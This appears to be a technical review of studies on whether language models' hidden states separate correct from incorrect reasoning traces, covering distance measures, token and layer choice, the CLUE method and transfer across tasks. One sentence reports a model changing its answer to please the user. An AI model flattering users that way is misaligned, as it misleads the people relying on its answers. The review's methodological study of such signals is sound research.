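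If a pooled centroid is a simple average of n traces, leaving a trace out of the average multiplies its distance to the centroid by n/(n − 1). This factor is the same for every trace, so neither the ratio nor the ranking of the distances changes.

### Which summary to report

The distance ratio is the mean distance of incorrect traces divided by that of correct ones. The gap relative to spread is the distance between the class centroids divided by the root-mean-square distance of traces from their own class centroid. A trace's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the other group. This runs from −1 to 1, and the silhouette score is the average over all traces. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) uses this score to measure how well a model's hidden states separate questions the model can answer from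 those it cannot. AUROC uses only the order of the distances.

One of these summaries can rise while another falls. The table gives all four for the eight pencil traces, before and after dividing each vector by its length.

| Summary | Original vectors | Unit vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Gap relative to spread | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Silhouette score | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.67 |

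Normalising makes the incorrect trace G look like a correct one, and only AUROC shows this clearly. The ratio stays above 3 because H is still far from the centroid, and the gap relative to spread rises.

The silhouette score has a different weakness. It measures how well the traces form two compact clusters, so it is low for the pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe. With the original vectors, the correct traces average 0.70 and the two incorrect ones average −0.29, because G and H are further from each other than from the correct traces. A negative score would normally suggest that a trace is in the wrong group, yet distance from the pooled centroid ranks these traces perfectly.

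Correct and incorrect traces can also be easy to separate when the distance ratio is close to 1. Suppose two groups are normally distributed with equal variance in each of 1,024 dimensions, the typical distance from a trace to its own group's centre is 1, and the centres are 0.3 apart. If 96.4% of the traces are correct, the ratio is only 1.04. But with so many dimensions, distances within each group vary by only about 2%, so this small difference gives an AUROC of about 0.90. A linear probe could do better, because each group has a standard deviation of about 0.03 along the line between the centres, which puts the centres almost ten standard deviations apart. The effect would be weaker in real hidden states, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

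The Mahalanobis distance that Diedrichsen and colleagues use gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot anyway. Calculating it requires inverting an estimate of the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of coordinates varies together. With 947 traces and 1,024 coordinates, the raw estimate cannot be inverted, so a researcher would first have to simplify it, for example by shrinking the estimated correlations towards zero.

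For picking out correct traces, the most direct measure is AUROC on held-out traces, calculated within each problem. It is undefined for a problem where every trace is correct or every trace is incorrect, and when a problem has only two incorrect traces, a small shift in one of them can change the AUROC a lot.

### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

Both Zhang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues illustrate the separation with plots made by principal component analysis, which doesn't use the correctness labels. If the traces differ mainly in length or method, the plot will show those differences and may hide a smaller one due to correctness. This is a particular risk for Liang and colleagues' plots, which combine many problems, because the largest differences may be between problems.

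Two directions may also capture little of the variation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reduced 2,880-number vectors from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to 100 principal components, and even these kept only 77.84% of the variance. Those vectors represented sentences instead of whole traces, so the figure for final tokens may differ.

A plot can also exaggerate a separation. In the example with 1,024 dimensions, a plot along the line between the centres would show two tight clumps far apart, because it leaves out nearly all the scatter. In the full space, the incorrect traces lie only 4% further from the pooled centroid than the correct ones. Archaeologists face the same problem when they compare the shapes of stone tools. *Exploring the utility of unretouched lithic flakes as markers of cultural change* plots only the first two components but runs its statistical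 tests on distances in the full space. Before testing, it randomly discards items from the larger group until the two groups are equal in size.

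## Which token and which layer should be compared?

Researchers disagree about whether to compare traces at the final token. Zhang and colleagues call it a "semantic bottleneck" that captures whether the reasoning was correct. Wang and colleagues write that it has "no semantic significance for reasoning" and use the anchor token instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested their choice by training models on GSM8K, with a reward that depended on how close each trace lay to its group's centroid. They tried three ways of turning a trace into one vector. One used the final token's hidden state, another averaged the hidden states of all tokens, and the last took a weighted average over tokens they expected to matter, such as mathematical operators and words like "therefore". The trained models reached these accuracies:

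| Vector for each trace | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | 61.25% | 73.88% | 82.34% |
| Average of all tokens | 58.74% | 71.05% | 79.45% |
| Weighted average of key tokens | 57.12% | 69.88% | 78.12% |

Using the final token gives an accuracy 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points higher than using the plain average. Zhang and colleagues report one accuracy per setting and list 1,000 GSM8K problems for validation. With that many problems, chance could move an accuracy near 60% by about three points in either direction. But if the three methods were equally good, the final token would have only a 1 in 27 chance of coming first at all three sizes, so its lead is probably real.

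This shows only that the final token works better than an average. In a 200-token trace, the final token makes up 0.5% of the average, so the average mostly reflects the intermediate steps rather than the result. Zhang and colleagues did not test the anchor token.

### Similarity around the answer

Suppose a trace for the pencil problem ends with "The answer is 27.", with the 27 inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The anchor token is "is", and the final token is the full stop. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between correct traces at positions before, inside and after the box. They also used their Qwen3-4B traces for 1,000 mathematics problems to compare pairs of correct traces with mixed pairs and pairs of incorrect ones. All results below are for the last layer.

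| Position | What the model writes next | Similarity of correct traces | Comparison with other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the reasoning | More reasoning | About 0.4 | Not reported |
| Anchor token | The command for the box | About 0.84 | Correct pairs are more alike |
| Start of the answer | The answer | Above 0.9 | All kinds of pairs are close to 1 |
| Final token | The end-of-text marker | Lower than in the answer | The three kinds overlap |

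Similarity is high at the start of the answer because the model predicts the next token directly from the last layer's hidden state, and correct traces are all about to continue with the same digits.

The anchor token is more interesting because the same command follows it in every trace, whether the trace's answer is right or wrong. If the hidden state reflected only the next token, all pairs would be about equally similar. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct traces are more alike because they lead to the same answer, and that they still differ because they reach it through different reasoning.

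Correct traces may also look more alike because they introduce their answers in more uniform ways. The anchor token might be "is" in one trace and a colon or a dollar sign in another, and a hidden state depends heavily on its own token. Comparing only traces with the same anchor token would test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They also give no average similarity for the other kinds of pairs, so the size of the difference is unclear.

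Their conclusion about the final token is plausible but goes beyond their data. They did not vary the format to test whether it causes the similarity at that token. They also pooled pairs from 1,000 problems, which can hide a difference within each problem. For example, correct pairs might have a similarity of 0.95 on one problem and 0.85 on another, while mixed pairs have 0.90 and 0.80. The correct pairs are more alike on both problems, but the pooled distributions overlap. Pooling would also blur the results at the anchor token, so the difference visible there is stronger evidence than the overlap at the final token.

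Wang and colleagues also found that training a model to make its correct traces more alike helped at the anchor token but not at the final token. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' training result, because Wang and colleagues aligned only traces already known to be correct, whereas Zhang and colleagues used distance to guess which traces were correct.

### Early and late steps

Both studies compare hidden states near the end of the trace. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through GSM8K problems one step at a time to find out when correct and incorrect traces begin to differ. Their prompt told the model to start each step with the word "Step" and a number, and to put a marker before its answer. They recorded the hidden state just before each step label and the answer marker, so the last recording is at the anchor token.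 They measured how far the last layer's hidden state moved during each step using cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity.

| Part of the trace | Euclidean distance moved (correct / incorrect) | Cosine distance moved (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 170.1 / 169.8 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Second-to-last step | 79.9 / 75.7 | 0.19 / 0.17 |
| Last step | 115.0 / 101.6 | 0.35 / 0.29 |

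Correct and incorrect traces moved about equally far during the first step, with no statistically significant difference. During the last step, incorrect traces moved 12% less than correct ones. Cosine distance shows the same pattern, so the late difference is at least partly in direction.

These distances are measured within a trace, not from a centroid. A trace that moves less during its last step could still end up anywhere, so the result doesn't show that incorrect traces are scattered. Sun and colleagues describe correct and incorrect traces as taking different paths to the same concentrated regions, one for each step. Two traces can also move equally far in different directions, so equal distances in the first step don't establish that the two groups took the same path there, as Sun and colleagues suggest they did.

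Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Probes that used the change in hidden state over the first step had an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers. Probes that used both the state at the anchor token and the change over the last step averaged 0.83, with a peak of 0.87 at layer 29.

The peak comes from one random seed for training the probe. Over three seeds, the best layer averaged 0.85. The end point alone averaged 0.86 over the same seeds when Sun and colleagues compressed it to 128 numbers, as they had done with the combined features. This difference is well within the variation between seeds, so the results don't clearly support their conclusion that the path a trace takes predicts correctness better than its end point alone.

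Sun and colleagues switched off random sampling, so each problem had only one trace, and the correct and incorrect traces came from different problems. Some of the late difference may therefore reflect the kinds of problems the model gets wrong. Correct and incorrect traces may also not always diverge late. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe did nearly as well after the first step as with the full trace.

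Traces also need to be compared at matching points. Sun and colleagues' probes identified the step a hidden state came from with over 90% accuracy in most cases. If one trace were measured before its third step and another before its fifth, much of the distance between them would come from the difference in step.

### Movement over a whole trace

Matching steps is harder in the long traces of reasoning models, which may backtrack and rarely number their steps. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, cut each trace into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states in each. If s₁ to s_N are the averages for N segments at one layer, their three measures are:

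- net change, ‖s_N − s₁‖ / N, which is the distance from start to end divided by the number of segments
- cumulative change, Σ‖sₙ − sₙ₋₁‖, which is the total distance travelled
- aligned change, the average cosine similarity between each move sₙ − sₙ₋₁ and the overall move s_N − s₁

One study averaged three measures of hidden-state change over layers. It tested three models of about 14 billion parameters on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and route-planning problems, with five traces per problem. The mean AUROCs were 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. Correct traces tended to travel a shorter total distance and move more directly towards their end point. Net and cumulative change depend by definition on the number of segments, so trace length may account for part of the result.

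Vilas and colleagues also found that net and cumulative change could reach an AUROC above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues found that correct and incorrect traces diverge late, but their probe on the first step still had an average AUROC of 0.63. Both studies found a weak early signal that grew stronger later. They defined "early" differently, though, since 4,000 tokens is much longer than the first step of a typical GSM8K solution.

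In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how much hidden states change from each token to the next. In Qwen3-0.6B, they changed more in correct traces than in incorrect ones, most clearly near the end of the trace and in the higher layers. Vilas and colleagues found less total movement in correct traces, which is compatible with more movement per token if those traces are shorter.

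The direction of the difference also depends on the model. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the average change between tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An AUROC below 0.5 means that correct traces tended to change less. Llama's AUROC on GSM8K was similar, at 0.39, although Sun and colleagues found that correct traces from the same model on the same problem set moved further during the last step. Both results can be true because the first measure averages small changes over the whole trace, while the second compares two points near its end. A claim that correct traces move more is therefore useful only if it specifies the model, the part of the trace and the distance measured.

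### Separation that appears and fades

Hidden states can also separate two groups clearly at one token and poorly a few tokens later. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) studied this in Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as it solved nested true-or-false expressions one part at a time. For each part, they grouped 256 expressions by whether that part was true or false and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the two groups.

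Their measure, manifold capacity, projects the hidden states onto random sets of directions and estimates N*, the number of directions needed for a flat boundary to separate the groups. Capacity is 2/N*, so it is high when a few random directions are enough. Unlike a probe, it involves no training.

Capacity for each part peaked just before the model wrote that part's result, then fell to near the baseline. It rose again, though less, when a later part required that result. Probe accuracy, however, stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two parts, so the information was still present, but the groups were no longer easy to separate from most angles. Chun and colleagues found the same rise and fall in two other models and in a task based on written descriptions of applicants.

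This experiment compared true and false intermediate results rather than correct and incorrect traces, so it does not show that correctness fades in the same way. It does offer a way to reconcile some of the results above. If correctness behaved like these intermediate results, it could be visible in the overall distances at the anchor token and hard to see in them by the final token, yet still be detectable with a probe. The overlap that Wang and colleagues found would then mean that cosine similarity is a poor detector at the final token, even though the hidden state still contains information about correctness.

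### Why distances grow with depth

Comparing layers has a different problem, because hidden states usually get longer as they pass through a model. Each layer adds a vector f to the hidden state h it receives, and the squared length of the result is:

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖f‖² + 2(h · f)

If f is at right angles to h, the last term is zero and the length still grows. For example, adding a vector of length 4 at right angles to one of length 3 gives a vector of length 5. The hidden state shrinks only if f points against h strongly enough. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) therefore describes a built-in bias towards growth unless the layers' updates systematically point against the existing hidden state.

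Measurements confirm that hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, but the amount varies between models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that hidden states became 4.3 times as long over the layers it examined in GPT-2 small and 4.4 times as long in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 times as long in Gemma-2-2B.

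This growth in vector length makes the increase in centroid distance across layers that Liang and colleagues report hard to interpret without the spread within each cluster. If every vector became 4.4 times as long, the distance between the centroids would also become 4.4 times as large, but the clusters would overlap just as much as before.

A longer vector also doesn't necessarily affect the model more. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that in common designs each layer normalises its input, so the next computation depends much more on the vector's direction than on its length. A single coordinate can become very large without changing that computation much, but if it varied between traces, it could still dominate the Euclidean distance between them.

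The gap between the groups relative to their spread does not change when every vector grows by the same factor. Dividing the gap by the average vector length is less reliable. If a layer adds the same large vector to every trace, the vectors usually get longer but the distances between them stay the same, so dividing by length makes the groups look closer together.

Unscaled distances can also affect how much each layer contributes to a score. Furuya and Tanimura combine layers into one score, giving more weight to layers where the hidden state changes more. The weight grows exponentially with the unscaled change, so at their default setting a layer whose change is ten units larger gets about 22,000 times the weight. A score that appears to combine many layers may therefore depend almost entirely on one or two.

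### Choosing a layer

No single layer has been shown to be best. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the best layer for the combined late features was 29 with one seed but 21 when they averaged over three seeds. The choice of layer mattered much less than the choice of token. Moving from the first step to the end of the trace raised the average AUROC by 0.20, while choosing the best layer instead of an average one raised it by about 0.04.

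The choice of token matters most in the last layer, where Wang and colleagues found that similarity between correct traces varied with position much more strongly than in earlier layers. In Chun and colleagues' experiment, separation rose first in the middle layers, at layers 13 to 15, and had risen in the others by the token just before the result. It also fell quickly in the middle layers afterwards. The best layer may therefore depend on the token, so testing layers at one position and then positions at one layer could miss the best combination.

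"Last layer" is also ambiguous. Many models normalise the hidden state once more before predicting the next token, and researchers can record it before or after that step. Sun and colleagues say they recorded it before. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as the final representation before the model calculates scores for the next token, which suggests that they recorded it after normalisation. Euclidean distances measured before normalisation are not directly comparable with those measured after it.

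### What a study should report

A study should identify the exact token it uses and what the model writes next. "The last token" could mean the last token before the answer, the full stop after the answer or the end-of-text marker. The study should also report how often the token differs between traces, and whether correct and incorrect traces are still separated when the token is the same.

The choice of token also depends on how many traces reach the length limit before giving an answer. These traces have no anchor token, so a comparison at that position leaves them out. A comparison at the last token includes them, but that token may fall mid-sentence, which could make them outliers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their reasoning.

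The most useful result is a curve showing the gap between correct and incorrect traces at every layer, with each gap divided by the spread at that layer. A study that highlights one layer should choose it using one set of problems and report its performance on another. The study should also state whether it recorded the last layer's hidden states before or after the final normalisation.

A fairly simple experiment could settle the disagreement between Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. A researcher could record hidden states at both the anchor token and the final token in the same traces, then calculate both distance from the centroid and pairwise similarity within each problem. Neither study reports this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of token and how much from the models, problems and measures.

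## Does the separation carry over to other problems, models and datasets?

Besides being correct, the six correct pencil traces start from the same prompt, end in 27 and solve the problem in only a few ways. Correct traces for a geometry problem share none of these other features with them. If centroids calculated from one set of problems still identify the correct traces on another, the correct traces must share something more general than an answer or a method. It could be correctness, or something that tends to go with it, such as length. Transfer would also let researchers calculate centroids on problems with an answer key and apply them to problems without one.

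Correct and incorrect traces can form clear clusters within every problem even when a rule learned from one problem fails on another. In the pencil example, the class centroids are (4, 3) for correct traces and (4, 7) for incorrect ones. Suppose that on another problem every hidden state is 10 higher in the second coordinate, so that the correct traces centre on (4, 13) and the incorrect ones on (4, 17). The two groups are still 4 apart, but both centres are closer to the incorrect pencil centroid than to the correct one. A rule based on the pencil centroids would therefore classify nearly every trace as incorrect.

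Liang and colleagues use the activation delta in their method, CLUE, to try to remove such shifts. If the wording of a problem moves the hidden states at the start and end of the reasoning by the same amount, subtracting one from the other cancels the shift. The subtraction does not cancel shifts that develop during the reasoning, such as those that arise because geometry solutions use different words from algebra solutions.

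### CLUE on new mathematics problems

CLUE works with reasoning models, which write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. It compares all traces at these two markers, so a difference in the last word of the answer cannot separate them.

Liang and colleagues label a new trace according to which of two centroids is nearer, that of the correct traces or that of the incorrect ones. They calculated these centroids separately for three models, Nemotron-1.5B, Polaris-4B and DeepSeek-8B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The traces used were solutions to problems from the 1983 to 2023 papers of the AIME, an American school contest, and to the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Answer-checking software labelled each solution correct or incorrect.

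Liang and colleagues tested CLUE on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, with 30 problems each and 64 new solutions per problem. The table compares CLUE's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common outcome, which follows from the share of correct traces they report. They give no such classification results for DeepSeek-8B.

| Model and test | Always guessing the larger class | CLUE | CLUE on correct traces | CLUE on incorrect traces |
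|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 87.4% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 51.3% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 70.1% |

The two models have similar accuracies, but CLUE beats guessing by 20 to 26 percentage points for Nemotron and by only about two for Polaris. On AIME 2024, CLUE misses almost half of Polaris's incorrect traces, and only about 56% of the traces it rejects are incorrect.

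CLUE still partly separates correct from incorrect traces in Polaris, though less well than in Nemotron, the smaller model. Its centroids come from equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces, so the rule doesn't take into account that Polaris is usually right. Guessing would score 50% on the average of the last two columns, which gives both groups equal weight, while CLUE scores 70% and 75% for Polaris and 80% and 85% for Nemotron.

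Liang and colleagues compare CLUE with GPT-4o as a judge without an answer key. GPT-4o did better when it received only the text after the reasoning. CLUE was more accurate than that version in all four comparisons, by 22 and 26 points for Nemotron but by only one and five for Polaris. On Polaris's AIME 2024 traces, however, GPT-4o scored higher, at 74% against 70%, if correct and incorrect traces get equal weight.

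These figures pool traces from all 30 problems. Nemotron failed all 64 attempts at each of seven AIME 2024 problems, and those attempts make up about 42% of its incorrect traces. A rule that detected only whether a problem was hard would classify all of those traces correctly.

### Choosing among 64 attempts

Choosing the right trace within a problem is a better test of CLUE because difficulty is fixed. Liang and colleagues ranked each problem's 64 traces by distance to the correct centroid alone, then took either the nearest trace or the most common answer among the nearest 4, 8 or 16. They also tested this ranking on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using the same mathematics centroids.

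| Model and test | Random trace | Nearest trace | Vote of all 64 | Vote of nearest 16 | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
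| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 83.8% |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2% | 52.5% | 56.6% | 59.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9% | 56.6% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 94.9% |

The headline result, Nemotron's rise from 56.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2024, is a gain of four problems out of 30. Even if the vote of the nearest 16 gained four problems and lost none, all four would favour it by chance one time in 16. Over all six AIME rows, it solves nine more problems out of 180 than the ordinary vote, and six of those nine come from Nemotron.

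The comparison with a random trace is stronger evidence that the separation carries over to new problems. On AIME 2024, Nemotron's nearest trace is correct for 20 problems, while choosing traces at random would give 13.5 on average and reach 20 less than 1% of the time. The nearest trace also beats a random one in the other five AIME rows, though usually by only a problem or two. Correct traces on new AIME problems therefore do seem to share something with correct traces on old ones.

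The table also compares the vote of the nearest 16 with DeepConf, which ranks traces by the model's own confidence, measured from the probabilities it gives its tokens. DeepConf ties with the vote in three of the nine rows and does worse in the other six. It is furthest behind with Nemotron on the AIME problems, by four questions on each exam. With DeepSeek-8B, the two methods are within one question of each other on all three tests.

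### From mathematics to science and other subjects

The evidence is much weaker on GPQA. For Polaris, the nearest trace is right 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a random trace. For the other two models, the nearest trace does better than a random one, by 4.6 and 1.7 points. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 198 questions. On a set that size, random choice could easily score several points above or below its average, so none of the three differences is convincing.

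Liang and colleagues emphasise voting, where Polaris rises from 56.6% to 59.6%, and conclude that the separation reflects "a fundamental property of reasoning, not domain-specific patterns". Polaris's rise amounts to six questions, while DeepSeek-8B gains three and Nemotron none. These gains are compatible with a little transfer from mathematics to science, but they cannot support a claim about reasoning in general.

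GPQA's multiple-choice format may hide some transfer. A trace counts as correct if it reaches the right option, even through bad reasoning or a guess. This also explains why at least one of 64 attempts is right on 84% to 95% of the questions. Lucky guesses are much rarer on AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

WebInstruct-verified is a broader collection, with questions on physics, law, finance and the humanities. CLUE labelled 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions correctly and 59.2% of Polaris's, compared with 54.0% and 48.1% for GPT-4o. The results table also lists counts of 1,263 and 2,737 for Nemotron, and 1,584 and 2,024 for Polaris. These are most likely the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, since Nemotron's add up to 4,000 and the test had about 1,000 questions. If so, always guessing the more common label would score 68.4% for Nemotron, eight points above CLUE,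 and 56.1% for Polaris, three points below it.

The hidden states may still contain useful information even though CLUE fell below that baseline. If CLUE was right equally often on correct and incorrect traces, its 60.4% accuracy would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.65 under ordinary bell-shaped distributions. That is a modest result, especially because Liang and colleagues recalculated the centroids from 5,000 WebInstruct training questions for this test. The result shows how well the method works when refitted to a mixed collection, not whether the mathematics centroids transfer to law or finance.

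*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) now describes its finding more cautiously, in wording that fits the results better. The 2025 version describes correctness as a "geometrically separable signature". The version published at a major language-processing conference in July 2026 instead reports "measurable geometric differences" and restricts the claim to tasks with a reliable way of marking answers.

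### Does reinforcement learning create the separation?

Liang and colleagues also argue that the separation depends on how a model was trained. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate correct solutions, so the model gets no explicit signal about wrong ones. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers over wrong ones, which could move the hidden states of right and wrong answers further apart.

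Their test uses only AIME 2024 and compares two models trained by imitation, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B, with two trained by reinforcement learning, Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B. When the imitation-trained models' traces were ranked using those models' own hidden states, a vote among the nearest 16 traces barely matched the ordinary vote or fell below it.

Liang and colleagues then ran traces written by one model through another and ranked them by the second model's hidden states. Ranking DeepSeek-7B's traces by Nemotron's hidden states gave 80.0% accuracy, one problem more than the ordinary vote's 76.7%. Ranking Qwen3-4B's traces by Polaris's hidden states gave 83.3%, one problem more than the 80.0% from Qwen3-4B's own hidden states.

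The main reranking results do not fit the claim well. Polaris was trained by reinforcement learning, but on AIME 2024 its vote of the nearest 16 is no better than its ordinary vote. DeepSeek-8B, which learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, gains one problem on each AIME paper and three questions on GPQA. If a gain of one problem is evidence of separation in Nemotron and Polaris, it should count for DeepSeek-8B too.

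Other studies found signs of separation in Qwen3-4B, one of the two models that supposedly lack it. Zhang and colleagues' plots for that model show compact groups of correct traces, and *Right Makes Might* reports that its correct traces are more alike at the anchor token. Neither study measured what CLUE did, so they don't directly refute the claim, but they make it unlikely that imitation-trained models generally lack separation.

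A gain in voting accuracy is also an indirect measure of geometry, because it depends on how often the ordinary vote fails on problems where some traces are correct, and this rate differs between models. Comparing four models that also differ in size and training data cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The closest pair is Qwen3-4B and Polaris-4B, which was trained from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. Measuring the AUROC within each problem at several points during that training would test the claim directly. Training a second copy of Qwen3-4B by imitation on the same problems would show whether any change came from reinforcement learning or just from more training.

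In the experiment with swapped models, one model processes traces that another model wrote. If its hidden states can help rank those traces, at least part of the signal must be recoverable from the text, because the text is all it receives from the other model.

### Is there one direction for correctness?

Comparing a trace's distances to two centroids is closely related to measuring its position along the line between them. For an activation delta x, a correct centroid s and an incorrect centroid f:

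‖x − f‖² − ‖x − s‖² = 2x · (s − f) + ‖f‖² − ‖s‖²

Only the first term on the right depends on the trace, so the rule sorts traces by how far they lie in the direction s − f. This is only approximate for CLUE, which averages unsquared distances over layers. Centroids can transfer from one task to another only if the direction from incorrect to correct is similar in both tasks.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared such directions across tasks in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They used multiple-choice questions, each followed by one of the candidate answers, rather than reasoning traces. For each of 50 questions, they took the final token's hidden state with the correct answer and, after unit normalisation, subtracted the average for the wrong answers. The direction is the average of the 50 differences, and candidates further along it score higher.

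Researchers tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and calculated directions for correctness from three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology questions in MMLU (a collection of exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The cosine similarities between directions were mostly below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. The researchers concluded that models have nearly independent directions for different kinds of correctness.

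*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which appears to be a later version of the paper, covers 12 models and reaches a different conclusion. The directions from the knowledge benchmarks are now similar to each other, and only the TruthfulQA direction is nearly at right angles to them. Hidden-state directions also score below the model's own output in all 36 comparisons on knowledge benchmarks, whereas the earlier version reported large gains over that output.

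The earlier version already contained signs that its directions for knowledge tasks were related. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by 20.4 points over the baseline, while the direction calculated from MMLU biology itself gave no improvement. This would be very strange if the two tasks had independent directions. A simpler explanation is that the MMLU direction was a poor estimate, since MMLU supplied only 10 to 30 examples per subject.

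Even 50 examples may be too few to compare directions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the average difference vector for ARC was 9.0 times as long as the typical standard deviation of a single coordinate. Averaging 50 vectors of 1,536 numbers leaves a random error about √(1,536/50) = 5.5 times as long as that standard deviation. By this rough calculation, the error accounts for 38% of the vector's squared length, and directions from two separate sets of 50 ARC questions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.62. For Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity would be about 0.37. Low similarity between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that their directions differ, unless it is well below the similarity between two samples from the same benchmark.

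The reversal about the model's own output may come from the choice of baseline. The earlier version scored each candidate by the probability of its text given the question, without showing the model the alternatives. The five models got only 35% to 48% of ARC questions right this way, compared with 25% for guessing. Models usually do much better when they choose from a list of all the options, so a stronger baseline could easily turn an apparent advantage into a deficit.

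TruthfulQA is the only exception that appears in both versions. In the earlier version, the ARC direction improved TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 38 to 45 points. Many wrong answers in TruthfulQA are confident statements of popular myths, so its direction may partly reflect tone.

In the test most relevant to reasoning traces, a model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and the ARC direction chose among them. Its choices were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% for perfect choices. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, because the direction came from short answers and the model wrote longer sentences. If that difference is enough to stop the direction from transferring, a direction from multiple-choice answers is unlikely to work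 on reasoning traces thousands of tokens long.

### Knowledge and reasoning tasks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found a related difference between knowledge and reasoning tasks. They trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of a multiple-choice question, before the model answered, to predict the correct option. On two knowledge benchmarks, probe accuracy rose steadily through the middle and later layers in all three models tested. On LogiQA and MathQA, which require logic and calculation, the best accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B were only 29% to 34%, compared with 24% or 28% for always choosing the most common option. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B did somewhat better, reaching 46% on LogiQA and 35% on MathQA.

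The two kinds of task used different prompts, which could have caused the difference, so the study also ran every benchmark with both prompts. The knowledge tasks remained easier to probe. A model is unlikely to represent the answer to a calculation before working through it, so this result isn't evidence against separation at the end of a trace. But it means that successful probing on factual questions is poor evidence about reasoning problems.

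The same study compared the hidden states for a question followed by its correct answer with those for the same question followed by a wrong answer. The two sets of states were more alike on the reasoning benchmarks than on the knowledge benchmarks. This may be because a wrong option in a calculation is often close to the correct answer (say, 27 and 28), while one in a factual question usually refers to something else.

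*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* reports one internal sign of error that carried over between tasks. As Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers, the spread of its attention across earlier tokens fluctuated more in incorrect responses than in correct ones. This held on a science benchmark and both reasoning benchmarks, in lower and upper layers. The share of near-zero values in the hidden states did not differ consistently between correct and incorrect responses. These results come from one model, so they don't show whether the sign carries over to other models.

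Probes trained to detect a model's errors show similar limits. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2025) found that hidden states at the exact answer tokens reveal errors, but that the probes generalise only between tasks requiring similar skills. Ying and colleagues' probes generalised widely but failed when a model had changed its answer to please the user. Together with CLUE's results, these findings suggest that transfer is realistic between similar tasks, such as old and new AIME problems, but must be tested again for each larger change.

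### What can be compared across models

Centroids cannot be compared directly across models. Hidden states have 2,048 dimensions in Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the distance between a centroid from one and a centroid from the other is undefined. Even when two separately trained models have the same number of dimensions, the same coordinate can represent different things in each. Distances measured within each model are not comparable either, because the norms of hidden states differ between models.

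Researchers can compare models by calculating the cosine similarity between two tasks' directions inside each one. They need to allow for noise in the directions, as the ARC example shows. Cosine similarities between individual hidden states need a different correction, because in some models even unrelated texts have highly similar hidden states. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* therefore subtracts the average similarity of random pairs from the same benchmark.

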